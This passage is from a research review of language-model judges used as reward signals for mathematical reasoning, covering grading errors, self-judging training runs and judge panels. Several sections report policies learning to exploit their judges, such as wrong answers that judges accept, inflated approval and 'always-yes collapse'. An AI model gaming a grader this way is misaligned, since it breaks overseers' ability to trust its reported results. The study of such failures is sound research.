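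GPT-4o, an older judge, was too lenient with one model's proofs and too strict with another's. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had it grade five models' proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory, using a reference answer. They compared its grades with those of three experts who didn't know which model had written which proof. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. When the models answered without special instructions, the experts' agreement averaged 0.68 with each other and 0.50 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, while the experts accepted 12%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was instructed to reason step by step, GPT-4o accepted none of its proofs, while the experts accepted 18%. Those proofs averaged 7,611 words, and the experts also struggled to follow them. With only 11 problems,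 a single proof changes a model's score by nine percentage points.

### Errors the judge does not see

The judges' clearest errors in QEDBench came from an abstract algebra problem whose statement was false. Some solvers "proved" it by falsely claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a kind of number system with an especially simple structure. The experts gave these proofs marks at or near zero, but nearly every judge gave them 0.9, a pass, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument mathematically sound.

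A false premise of this kind can support a long and otherwise correct deduction. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes an example from First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. One question asks whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. Gemini 2.5 Flash asserted that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without proof or citation, and deduced from it, by valid steps, that the answer is yes. To catch the error, a judge would have to know or work out that the supposed fundamental result is false.

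Some unsound derivations contain no false line. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sort the failures on First Proof into four kinds: inventing a citation, asserting an unproved premise as common knowledge, solving a different problem without saying so, and carrying out each local step correctly without showing that the steps fit together. A judge that examines one line at a time would find no error in a correct solution to a different problem, or in a proof in symplectic geometry that smooths a surface correctly near every corner but never checks that the smoothed pieces are compatible where they overlap.

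Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to detect unproved premises automatically in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program searched for phrases such as "standard argument" and "well-known", and a smaller Gemini model judged whether each flagged sentence made an important claim without support. Their own manual audit found that all eight proofs depended on an unproved premise. The program found such a premise in four of the eight proofs, and all five sentences it confirmed were real cases. In the four proofs it missed, Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold, without using any of the phrases the program searched for. The sample is tiny, and because it contains no sound proofs, it can't show how often the method would wrongly flag one.

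How well a judge detects errors also depends on the field, which is a form of class miscalibration. In QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick marked combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max marked them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 marked proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts. An average inflation of 0.36 must fall mainly on flawed proofs, because a correct proof can't score above 1. In GRPO, this makes it harder to tell correct proofs from flawed ones within each group, whereas an equal bonus for every solution to a problem would cancel out.

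A judge may also respond to a proof's appearance. Gonzalez and colleagues found weak correlations between the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof and the marks from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16). The marks from GPT-5.2 Pro, which followed the experts' most closely, didn't show this pattern, which suggests that the correlations don't arise because better proofs contain more formulas. For training, this bias is more worrying than one between fields, because a policy can add notation to any solution but can't change the field of a problem.

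### Errors the judge notices but does not count

One QEDBench problem required a function whose p-th power has a finite integral but no other power does. A solver's construction failed for every power below p. The judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, identified this failure and called it fundamental, but still defended a mark of 0.5 by saying that the proof established part of the result. In another case, the judge said a submission had no mathematical argument, only a restatement of the problem and a software error message, but gave it 0.5 for correct context and formatting. The experts gave such submissions zero.

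Neither mark reaches 0.9, so a judge that converted its marks to pass or fail would have rejected both. They do more harm if the mark itself is the reward, because an empty answer then gets the same reward as a proof with half its substance intact. Gonzalez and colleagues also tried instructions that allowed only pass or fail, and the lenient judges still passed many proofs that the experts had failed, so partial credit alone doesn't explain the leniency.

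In the main experiment, the judges gave a mark first and explained it afterwards, so a judge may have found a flaw only when it had to justify the mark. Gonzalez and colleagues report that in other runs, where judges could write an analysis before or after deciding, they often identified substantial flaws yet gave generous marks. The paper gives no count, so it is unclear how many false acceptances arise this way.

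Human graders can also give substantial credit to a solution they recognise as wrong. One QEDBench problem asked for a symmetric diagram made of convex polygons, which is known to be impossible in general. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the impossibility but gave an attempted construction 0.5. An expert called Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt wrong, citing a similar impossibility result, but gave it 0.75. Part of the measured disagreement between judges and experts must therefore come from the experts' marks.

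A judge can also be too harsh. One problem asked for a proof of an equivalence that holds in only one direction, and one solver gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample accurate but gave the solution 0.75, a fail, because it did not prove the equivalence. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to try to prove false statements instead of refuting them.

If grading errors come partly from how a model chooses the mark, a better procedure for choosing it should help even when the model stays the same. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair the defences were. The resulting marks agreed better with the human marks than a majority vote over 16 separate gradings did. The gain may instead come from closer reading, since the model has to return to the proof to defend each mark.

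### Gaps the judge fills

Gap-filling is easiest to study when all the premises are written down. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated logic puzzles by working backwards from a conclusion to a set of premises, so that each puzzle had between 2 and 19 known proofs. In a typical puzzle, the solver works out whether someone can enter a vault, given rules about PINs, fingerprints and escorts. The solver must state which premises each step uses. A step that leaves out a premise it needs is invalid, even if that premise is in the puzzle and the conclusion is true.

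A judge that has read the whole puzzle can easily supply the missing premise without noticing that the solution never used it. A symbolic solver receives only the premises that the step cites, so it can't. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches with human annotators' decisions on whether proofs were valid:

| Method | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with a reference | 77.3% | 71.5% |
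| The same model in thinking mode, with a reference | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge, with a reference | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with a solver checking each step | 98.8% | 95.2% |

As a judge with reference proofs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the annotators on 71.5% of proofs. When it only translated the steps into formal logic and a solver checked them, agreement rose to 95.2% without any reference. The model evidently understood the steps well enough to translate them, and so much of its trouble as a judge was in deciding whether they followed. But the percentages don't separate filled gaps from other mistakes, and these puzzles are much easier to formalise than research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a looser form of translation on research papers whose authors later corrected errors.

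These figures also help check the 30-step calculation, which assumed that mistakes are independent. The puzzles' known proofs average six steps, so if DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's errors were independent and any one of them made its verdict on the whole proof wrong, 77.3% agreement on steps would mean only about 21% agreement on proofs. The actual agreement on proofs was 71.5%, which suggests that its errors cluster in certain proofs or that many of them don't change the verdict. A judge that errs on 1% of sound steps may therefore reject fewer than 26% of correct 30-step proofs.

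A judge can be right to fill a gap, since prose proofs leave out standard steps. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the judges' harshness in complex analysis to their requiring derivations where the experts accepted implicit steps in routine integrations. Telling a judge never to fill in missing steps would therefore make it reject more correct proofs. The judge has to distinguish a step that any reader in the field could fill in from one that contains the difficulty of the problem. In the derivation with x + 2y = 9, the missing case takes one line to check, and graders could reasonably disagree about how much to deduct for omitting it.

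### Judging one's own work

Besides sharing the policy's misconceptions, a model that judges its own work might favour solutions in its own style. Gonzalez and colleagues tested for favouritism within model families by fitting a regression that predicted each judge's mark from the experts' mark, the judge's identity, and whether the judge and the solver came from the same family. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharing a family changed the mark by −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT, −0.014 for DeepSeek and +0.033 for Gemini. They conclude that self-preference is negligible compared with the judges' general leniency.

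This is fair evidence against a broad preference for the style of a judge's own model family, but weaker evidence about how models judge their own proofs, because only Gemini 3 Pro marked its own. The GPT, Claude and DeepSeek judges marked proofs by other models in their families. Gemini 3 Pro is also the only judge with a positive effect. This could be a coincidence, or it could be because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the best proofs and a simple adjustment for quality may not fully account for that.

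A small average effect can also hide a larger one on failed proofs, where it matters most. Gemini 3 Pro's proofs passed 86.4% of the time, so 13.6% failed. If it marked its own failed proofs 0.25 too high and its other proofs fairly, the average effect would be 0.136 × 0.25 = 0.034, almost exactly the measured value. Marking all its own proofs about 0.034 too high would give the same average. Distinguishing the two would require comparing how often a judge accepts its own wrong proofs with how often it accepts equally wrong proofs by other models.

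Nader and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge so that GPT-5 would not grade its own answers. GPT-4o accepted 82% of GPT-5's graduate-level proofs and the experts accepted 81%, so there is no sign that GPT-4o favoured a model from the same company. This result may not carry over to a policy judged by a frozen copy of itself, because those two start with the same blind spots, while two models from one company may have quite different ones.

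### From fixed solutions to a policy in training

A test on fixed solutions measures how well a judge grades proofs that nobody wrote to get a high score from it. The false-positive rate from the test may therefore no longer apply once training changes the proofs.

A test set may contain no examples of a flaw that appears many times in training. Suppose one kind of convincing but wrong argument appears in one of every 2,000 solutions. A set of 1,300 proofs, about the size of QEDBench, has a 52% chance of containing none, and one or two examples would hardly change the measured error rate. A training run that samples 64 solutions to each of 10,000 problems would produce about 320 examples even if the policy never changed. If the judge accepts them, GRPO reinforces them from the start.

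A poor result on a fixed test doesn't prove that training will fail either. A judge might accept 38% of wrong proofs because its verdicts are partly random, with no kind of wrong proof accepted more often than another. Or it might accept the same 38% every time, in which case the policy can learn to write proofs like those. One verdict per proof isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

Repeated verdicts can help show whether a judge's mistakes are random or tied to particular proofs. If GPT-5 had accepted each of the 48 wrong proofs at random with a probability of 7/48, a majority vote over five verdicts would have accepted about one of them. But Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither voting nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution solved the problem of it accepting wrong proofs. Its mistakes therefore seem to be tied to particular proofs. Whether a policy can learn to write such proofs for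 new problems depends on what they have in common, and a fixed test can't establish that.

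## Training runs in which self-judging raised accuracy

The only way to find out whether a policy will learn to exploit its judge is to train it on the judge's verdicts. Most label-free reinforcement learning relies on confidence or majority vote instead, as Wang, Liu and colleagues note in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026). But a few groups have trained on a model's verdicts while tracking true accuracy with a formal check, and in some of their runs accuracy rose.

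### Countdown under different judge prompts

Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown with four different judge prompts, revising the wording to reduce false acceptances. They used a program to track how many wrong answers the frozen judge rejected. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all of them under every prompt. Under the three less explicit prompts, the policy later learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The rejection rate dropped sharply, and the judge's reward stopped tracking the formal reward. Under the most explicit prompt, the judge's reward continued to track the formal reward.

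With that prompt, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, about as much as in a run where a program gave the rewards. Responses also grew longer at a similar rate in both runs, and Simonds and colleagues attribute this growth to the policy learning to search through combinations before answering. This is direct evidence that a model's verdicts can replace a formal check on Countdown. However, Simonds and colleagues needed the formal check to find out which prompt worked. On a task without a formal check, they could not have told from the judge's reward alone that the other three prompts had failed.

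He et al. later adapted a prompt from this work. The prompt instructs the judge to confirm that the expression contains only the given numbers, uses every number exactly once, is a valid expression, not an equation, and equals the target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 5 + 3) ÷ 2 passes. The expression (7 × 3) − 2, which Simonds et al. give as a valid solution, would fail because it leaves out the 5, so a judge needs to know the rules as well as the arithmetic. The ban on equations probably keeps the judge from accepting an answer that ends in "= 19" but gets the arithmetic wrong.

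He and colleagues trained two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, by having them judge their own Countdown expressions. They used 4,000 problems for training and 1,000 for validation. For comparison, they also trained the models with a formal check and with a confidence reward, a kind that eventually led to collapse in their other experiments. Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-judging than with the confidence reward. Around step 200, the accuracy of the judge's rewards dipped, which they interpret as the policy trying to exploit the judge. The accuracy of the rewards then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising.

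A reward accuracy just over 0.5 isn't impressive in itself, since a judge that accepts everything can match it once the policy is right more than half the time. The rise in true reward is much better evidence, because He and colleagues measured it with a program that the policy couldn't influence.

The 1.7B base model learned only with a second, stricter prompt, which told the judge to reject any answer that was empty or contained words, to calculate the expression's value, and not to look for a solution of its own. The instruction-tuned version learned with either prompt, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. He and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow instructions is the key to self-judging. That is plausible, but the tuned model started out more accurate than the base model ever became, and it may also have been better at arithmetic. Because the same model wrote and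 judged the expressions, the comparison can't isolate the judge's contribution.

### Integrals

Integrals are harder to solve than Countdown puzzles, but many are easy to check. If the policy gives x sin x + cos x as the integral of x cos x, the judge can differentiate that answer to get sin x + x cos x − sin x. This simplifies to x cos x, so the answer is right. Differentiation follows fixed rules, so the judge does not need to be able to find the integral.

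Simonds and colleagues began with fairly simple integrals whose answers they knew. Qwen 2.5 7B, judging its own answers, had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 10% each, a discrimination of about 0.8. The policy's accuracy rose on both the training and the test problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, a much stronger model, had a discrimination of only 0.55 on the university-level proofs in QEDBench. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to check.

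It is less clear how much of this rise came from better mathematics. The formal check required answers in the syntax of SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, and the untrained policy often got the syntax wrong. Simonds and colleagues put its accuracy at 54% after allowing for formatting mistakes, well above its initial formal score. The judge was more tolerant of bad syntax, so some of its apparent false acceptances were probably correct answers that SymPy couldn't parse. The judge's correct acceptances also started higher and grew more slowly than the formal score, as expected if part of the formal gain came from better syntax.

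The false-positive rate rose during training even though the judge was frozen. Simonds and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fall in the number of wrong answers that the judge rejected. As in the earlier example of subtle flaws, training removes the errors that the judge catches, so the ones it misses make up a larger share of the errors that remain. In this run, the rate rose slowly enough for accuracy to keep improving.

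A harder test was the 20-problem qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Most participants score between 15% and 30%, and about 73% is usually enough to qualify. Qwen 2.5 7B generated practice integrals, solved them and judged its own answers, with the judge again frozen. Its exam score reached 43% before levelling off, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the base model. They marked the final answers by hand so that syntax errors wouldn't count against either model.

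This is a modest gain on a small exam. If the 8% means percentage points, the gain equals 1.6 problems, and the policy's lead over GPT-4o, which scored 42%, equals a fifth of a problem. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of integral, because the training set was 9,000 variants designed to resemble the exam's own problems.

A formal check seems to allow much more progress than self-judging. In *LADDER* (2025), Simonds and Akira Yoshiyama trained a 7B model on synthetic integrals, with a numerical check in place of a judge. The model scored well above 73% after further training aimed at the exam questions it still got wrong. The extra training makes the comparison with the self-judged run unequal, but the result shows that 43% was not the limit for a model of this size.

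Simonds and colleagues got their largest gain on the exam in a run with a separate judge. GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned from the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model, and the policy's score rose from 50% to 67%, 25 points above GPT-4o's own score. The policy was still improving when they stopped the run because of the cost of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was less sensitive to prompt wording than Qwen and harder to exploit, but this run also used a stronger policy, so it is unclear how much of the larger gain was due to GPT-4o.

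### Checklists for following instructions

Self-judging would be most useful on tasks with no single correct response. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied one such task, following detailed instructions, in a form that a program could still check. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points or forbid a particular word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, a judge answered them one at a time, and the reward depended on how many requirements the response met. The policy was a version of Cohere's small model Command R7B. It was tested on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify.

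They trained the policy with different judges while keeping the checklists and the training procedure the same:

| Source of the reward | IFEval score after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.89% |
| The initial policy as judge | 73.83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 84.00% |
| Rule-based program | 87.20% |

The policy did not improve when the judge was a copy of its initial self, but it gained about ten points with the largest judge. A program could easily check many of these requirements, so being easy to check is evidently not enough if the judge can't check them reliably.

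The result was worse when the policy and the judge shared parameters and changed together, with the IFEval score falling from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The reward could rise either because the responses improved or because the judge became more likely to answer yes, and nothing in the training favoured better responses. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse".

They prevented it by also training the judge, using examples with known labels and recent responses that the judge had labelled fairly consistently over several attempts. They also penalised yes votes on disputed items in responses that had not met every requirement. With three votes per item, training the judge on the labelled examples alone gave a score of 75.56% after 100 steps, and adding recent responses raised it to 76.27%. Eight votes per item raised it to 77.02%, about three points above the starting score.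 The model improved by judging its own work, but it still relied on external supervision through the known labels.

Breaking the task into separate questions helped the weaker external judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Its discrimination was 0.14 when it judged whole responses and 0.59 when it judged single checklist items. After 500 steps, the policy scored 84.20% with checklists and 80.80% with whole-response verdicts. One reason may be that averaging several answers cancels out some of the noise. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4, but the variance of an average over eight independent ones is at most 1/32. However, averaging also gives partial credit to incomplete responses. With GPT-OSS-120B, whole-response verdicts did slightly better, at 85.58% against 85.00% for checklists.

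A judge with a discrimination of only 0.14 raised the score by almost seven points. This is consistent with the theory of evenly spread errors, in which any positive discrimination raises accuracy. Another explanation, suggested by Dash and colleagues, is that some of the judge's apparent errors were reasonable objections to content that the program ignores. For example, if a prompt asks for two science fiction books, the program can count the titles but can't check their genre.

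The choice of model to write the checklists also mattered. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, checklists written by the initial policy gave a score of 75.07% after 200 steps, while those written by DeepSeek-R1 gave 82.41%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using a stronger model to choose what to check.

### Learning to judge from an answer key

If a policy is too poor a judge to train itself, an answer key can teach it to judge better. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, did this during ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. At the end of each solution, they looked at the probability that the model would next produce a particular token that it normally never uses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the natural logarithm of this probability was about −23 before training, whatever the solution. They defined the model's score for its own solution as

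score = 0.1 × (log-probability + 23)

Training pushed the score towards 1 for solutions that matched the answer key and towards 0 for the others. A score of 1 corresponds to a log-probability of −13, which is a probability of about two in a million and still too small to affect what the model writes. A score above 0.5 counts as the model accepting its solution.

Yang and colleagues measured judging by the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct solutions the model accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. They call this an F1 score, though it differs from the usual F1. Tossing a coin would score 50%. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.9% before training when prompted to judge its own solutions. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy at solving problems from 14.8% to 41.8%, but its judging score only to 49.2%. With the additional training, its judging score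 reached 79.6%, about the same as a 72-billion-parameter reward model's score on the same solutions.

The better judging raised solving accuracy only from 41.8% to 42.7%. The method also worked less well outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, the F1 score was only 65–70%, and performance fell when Yang and colleagues used the model's scores as part of the reward. A small model supplied the correctness labels for these questions, so errors in those labels may have been partly responsible.

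In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained solving and judging separately. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 1,000 steps, rewarding the model either only for solving mathematics problems or only for correctly judging its own solutions. An answer key determined both rewards. They then tested each model's solving on six benchmarks and its judging on another model's solutions.

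| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to solve problems did not reliably make them better judges. The smallest model's judging barely changed and the 3B model's got worse, although the 7B model's improved nearly as much as it did from training to judge. A self-judging model therefore may not become a better judge just by becoming a better solver.

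Learning to judge, by contrast, improved solving about as much as training to solve did, and the resulting models wrote shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues think this is because these models are better at noticing their own mistakes. When they gave the 7B models partial solutions with planted errors, the one trained to judge reached the right answer most often. Another, simpler reason may be that judging a final answer can require solving the problem, so training to judge would also be practice at solving.

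This makes the three-point gain in *Soft-SVeRL* harder to interpret. The policy was learning to judge from labelled examples while also learning from its own verdicts, and Dash and colleagues do not report a run with judge training alone. Some of the improvement may have come from the labels rather than the self-assigned reward.

### What the successful runs had in common

The clearest cases of self-judging without labels are Countdown and the integrals. In both, the answers are short and easier to check than to find, and the judge saw only the answer. Experiments have tested some of the conditions that might explain success, but others have simply occurred together:

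| Condition | Has an experiment varied it? |
|---|---|
| Explicit instructions for the judge | Yes, by Simonds and colleagues and by He and colleagues |
| A check divided into separate questions | Yes, by Dash and colleagues |
| A judge able to carry out the check | Yes, by Dash and colleagues, with the policy and the checklists held fixed |
| A frozen judge | Partly; the frozen and updated judges of Dash and colleagues ran for different numbers of steps |
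| A task that is easier to check than to solve | No |
| Short answers | No |
| A judge that sees only the answer | No |

The strongest evidence is that the judge's instructions and ability matter, since changing either one could turn a successful run into one with no gain or a loss in accuracy. Results from Countdown can't establish whether a small model could judge itself successfully on longer answers, or on problems where checking takes as much work as solving.

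The effect of hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge would be easier to test, by training the same policy on the same integrals twice, once with a judge that sees only the answer and once with a judge that sees the whole derivation. The external judges in *Soft-SVeRL* read entire responses and still produced large gains, so restricting what the judge sees isn't always necessary. The restriction may matter more for a weaker judge, because explanations give the policy more ways to mislead it. Hiding them doesn't remove the danger, though, since the policies that exploited the weaker Countdown prompts did so through the answer alone.

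Like an answer key, a judge that sees only the answer can't penalise a false step in a derivation that reaches the correct answer. The Countdown and integral runs of Simonds and colleagues therefore don't show whether self-judging can improve derivations.

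## Training runs in which only the judge's approval rose

When Zhou trained a model on GSM8K word problems using the model's own verdicts, the judge ended up accepting 94% of the answers though only 20% were correct. This happened even though the problems look well suited to self-judging, since each needs only a few steps of arithmetic.

### Self-judging on word problems

Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. A policy that is rarely wrong gives the judge few errors to accept, so to lower the policy's accuracy without changing the problems, Zhou turned off its thinking mode and told it to return only a final answer and a trace of its work. Zhou then trained the policy with two rounds of DPO, each on accepted and rejected answers to 128 questions.

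On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end it hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. When Zhou had the original judge mark wrong answers to a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after, so a change in the answers themselves must explain much of the rise in acceptance. The wrong answers that passed were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic. They had become shorter on average, which rules out padding as the explanation.

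To test whether the judge's reward caused the rise in approval, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's approval and true accuracy barely changed. With the judge's reward, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation. But two short rounds of this training improved accuracy only slightly even with a perfect reward, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in approval.

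The result partly carries over to other models. With Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat. Approval did not rise in the other two. In the three affected runs, the outputs got longer and over 40% reached the length limit, so the policy did not gain approval in the same way as Qwen3-4B. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

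The gap was also much smaller when Qwen3-4B could write out its reasoning. On a variant of GSM8K, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. This is partly because there were far fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, though it still accepted 54% of them.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

Zhou had several other judges grade the same answers, and also formed a panel of three that accepted an answer only if every member did. If the policy had only exploited quirks of its own judge, the other judges should have caught the errors.

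| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect, in which the panel did barely better than Llama-3.1-8B alone. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average.

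Roughly half of the panel's lost discrimination came from rejecting more correct answers, so convincing errors explain only part of the decline. The panel's true-positive rate, which equals its discrimination plus its false-positive rate, fell from about 75% to 64%.

Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model. Each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, and no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises. The judges decide independently on answers of a given plausibility. The panel can combine their verdicts by any rule that passes an answer when all the judges accept it and never fails an answer because one more judge accepted it. Zhou's Proposition 2 states that the panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer then never falls as plausibility rises, and that it approaches certainty wherever every judge's chance does. The first part holds because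 greater plausibility can only turn individual rejections into acceptances, which never make the panel fail an answer it would otherwise have passed.

Suppose, for example, that each of three judges accepts 20% of clumsy errors and 90% of plausible ones. The panel's false-positive rate then depends on which errors the policy makes:

| Rule | Half of the errors are plausible | All of the errors are plausible |
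|---|---|---|
| One judge | 55% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 54% | 97% |
| All three must accept | 37% | 73% |

When three judges each accept 55% of errors, a panel that requires all three to approve accepts 37% before training, and training can raise this to 73%. The panel would start at only 17% if their mistakes were unrelated, but the judges assess plausibility in similar ways. A majority vote ends up worse than a single judge.

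The proposition assumes that the judges share one standard of plausibility, but doesn't show that real judges do. A judge that reliably rechecked the arithmetic would break the assumption, because polishing an answer wouldn't make that judge more likely to accept a wrong sum. In Zhou's measurements, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts had been independent. This excess fits the assumption, but it could also arise if the same problems were hard for all three judges.

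A more direct test is to use the panel as the reward. After this training, the panel accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. This is some evidence that the policy did not just learn a separate trick for each panel member, since such tricks would be less likely to work on another judge. However, Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy and one of the panel's judges, so a judge from an unrelated family would have been a better test.

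### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) removed two unusual features of these runs by letting the policy write out its reasoning and training it with GRPO against separate, frozen judges. The experiments covered twelve policy-judge pairs, drawn from Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge read a GSM8K problem and a solution and answered only "yes" or "no". To compute the reward, Wang took the relative probability of "yes" and rescaled it to fit the actual correctness of solutions from before training.

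In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge, with 7 billion parameters, scored this solution 0.82 and accepted it, although redoing one addition would have exposed the error.

An AI agent classified 220 answers that the judge had accepted but Wang's answer checker had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Nearly all were fluent, confident solutions without the meaningless strings that can also fool a judge.

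The table shows seven of the twelve pairs. Accuracy and acceptance refer to 200 problems that Wang kept out of training.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Accuracy, before and after 150 steps | Answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
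| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

No pair's average accuracy rose by more than 3.7 percentage points at any stage, which is about one standard error with 200 problems. A gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but the large losses under the weaker judges are clear. At the start, every judge ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more often than chance, so the policies should have improved if the judges' errors had been evenly spread. Rescaling the scores to match the initial solutions didn't prevent the losses, as the earlier example of the fluent and terse derivations would suggest.

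Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason its accuracy stayed flat when they provided the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them. Its collapse under the weakest judges is still evidence against those judges.

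### Rising training accuracy without better answers

These runs could have looked successful early on, because in eleven of the twelve pairs the share of correct solutions among those the policy wrote during training rose at first. For the 0.5B policy, this share started at about 22% and peaked at between 29% and 47% in the pairs where it rose. The rise was mostly due to sharpening, in which the policy concentrates on answers it already favours.

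During training, the policy samples its solutions, so it sometimes gives an unlikely wrong answer even to a problem it can usually solve. Sharpening raises training accuracy by making such answers rarer. Suppose a policy answers one problem correctly half the time and scatters its other attempts over many wrong answers. It answers a second problem correctly 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average sampled accuracy is 30%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, that average rises to 50%, because it always solves the first problem and never the second. Wang measured held-out accuracy by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In this example, greedy decoding would typically have given the same two answers before training.

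Wang checked this by measuring both kinds of accuracy on the same 200 problems after 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge. Sampled accuracy rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one, while greedy accuracy changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, both within the margin of error. Most of the improvement in sampled accuracy came on problems that the policy already solved with greedy decoding. Some of the improvement was real, though, since the larger policy's sampled accuracy on problems it got wrong with greedy decoding rose from 12% to 22%.

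The answer-key runs also showed mostly sharpening after 50 steps, so sharpening isn't a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge. But it makes a run look productive while exploitation is beginning. Accuracy on training samples is therefore poor evidence of progress, even when the check is perfect.

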